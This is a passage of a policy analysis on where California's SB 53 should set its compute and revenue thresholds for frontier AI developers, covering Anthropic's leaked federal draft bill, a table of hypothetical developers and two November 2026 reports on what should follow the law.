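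Safety advocates disliked the draft for a different reason. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has since promised changes. These complaints concern the government's powers over a covered developer, so moving the compute line would not resolve them.

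The draft could also make California's choice of compute threshold nearly irrelevant, because it would stop states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation, which make up most of SB 53. Anthropic's June framework had opposed overriding state law unless the federal regime at least matched the framework's strongest measures, so much of the argument over the draft is about whether it meets that condition.

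### Which companies a lower line would add

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring few of the best-known American labs under SB 53, because the law already covers most of them. It would mainly add models, probably including many of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that about twice as many models will be above 10^25 as above 10^26 at the end of 2028. Amazon would be newly covered if it has no model above 10^26 but trained Ergo with more than 10^25, and its revenue would immediately make it a large frontier developer.

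The size test determines how the law treats all other developers. The developers in the table below are hypothetical. The middle column changes only SB 53's compute figure, which gives roughly the two-tier structure of the draft federal bill.

| Developer | SB 53 today | SB 53 at 10^25 | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million revenue, $60 million AI research budget | Outside | Basic duties | Outside |
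| Lab with no product: 5 × 10^25, no revenue, $2 billion AI research budget | Outside | Basic duties | Covered |
| Car maker: 2 × 10^25, $50 billion revenue but none from AI, $300 million AI research budget | Outside | All duties | Outside |
| Efficient AI company: 8 × 10^25, $3 billion AI revenue | Outside | All duties | Covered |
| Open-weight developer: 3 × 10^24, $1 billion AI revenue | Outside | Outside | Outside |

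Lowering only the exponent in the compute threshold would bring in the efficient AI company, which is the strongest reason to do it. But the law would then treat the car maker more strictly than the lab with $2 billion to spend on research, because SB 53 counts all revenue and ignores spending. Anthropic's criteria distinguish better between these two, but they depend on a research budget that a private company need not publish, so the framework is harder to verify externally.

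The last row resembles DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which were each trained with about a third of 10^25 operations. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Lowering the compute line tenfold, to 10^25, would still have missed V3. The companies' newer models may have crossed 10^25, in which case DeepSeek's place in the table would depend on the size test. DeepSeek could fall just short of the revenue line for 2026 and still spend more than $1 billion a year on research.

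SB 53 would place only light basic duties on the start-up in the table, and its penalty section would not apply. Sacks's argument about costs is therefore a weak objection to lowering the current law's compute threshold. It would be a stronger objection to a law that required every frontier developer to pay for outside evaluations.

### Two reports from November 2026

California may soon consider such a law, and two reports published in November discuss what should follow SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that choosing which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Their summary doesn't recommend a specific threshold. They also write that SB 53 should not be the last such law, which is an argument for revisiting SB 53's definitions as evidence arrives.

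Several people behind the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with an interest in where the thresholds are set. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group and is one of the report's 13 authors, did his part of the work at Carnegie and now works at Anthropic, the main advocate of a 10^25 compute threshold. Dean Ball, who sat on the report's advisory group and had earlier argued for regulating companies by their AI spending, is now at OpenAI. Another author, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves are relevant when any of these organisations cites the report, though they don't discredit it.

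The state's own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed on 18 November. Newsom had ordered it in September, and its four outside advisers included Alondra Nelson, whose 2024 comment the working group had quoted in arguing against a single metric for every law. The governor's announcement calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Taken literally, that would cover even a three-person start-up and remove the threshold. But it also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which implies some threshold, though it gives no figure for compute or revenue.

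A requirement to test models during training would have to depend on something the developer knows before training begins. Planned compute, planned spending or company size could serve as the main trigger, but test scores and user numbers could not. The testing question also connects the state's report to the Department of Technology's review, since the Legislature could have both in January 2027. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, a start-up would have a few hours of paperwork under SB 53, but complying could cost it a large part of its budget if the law also required independent testing throughout a training run for every developer above that threshold.
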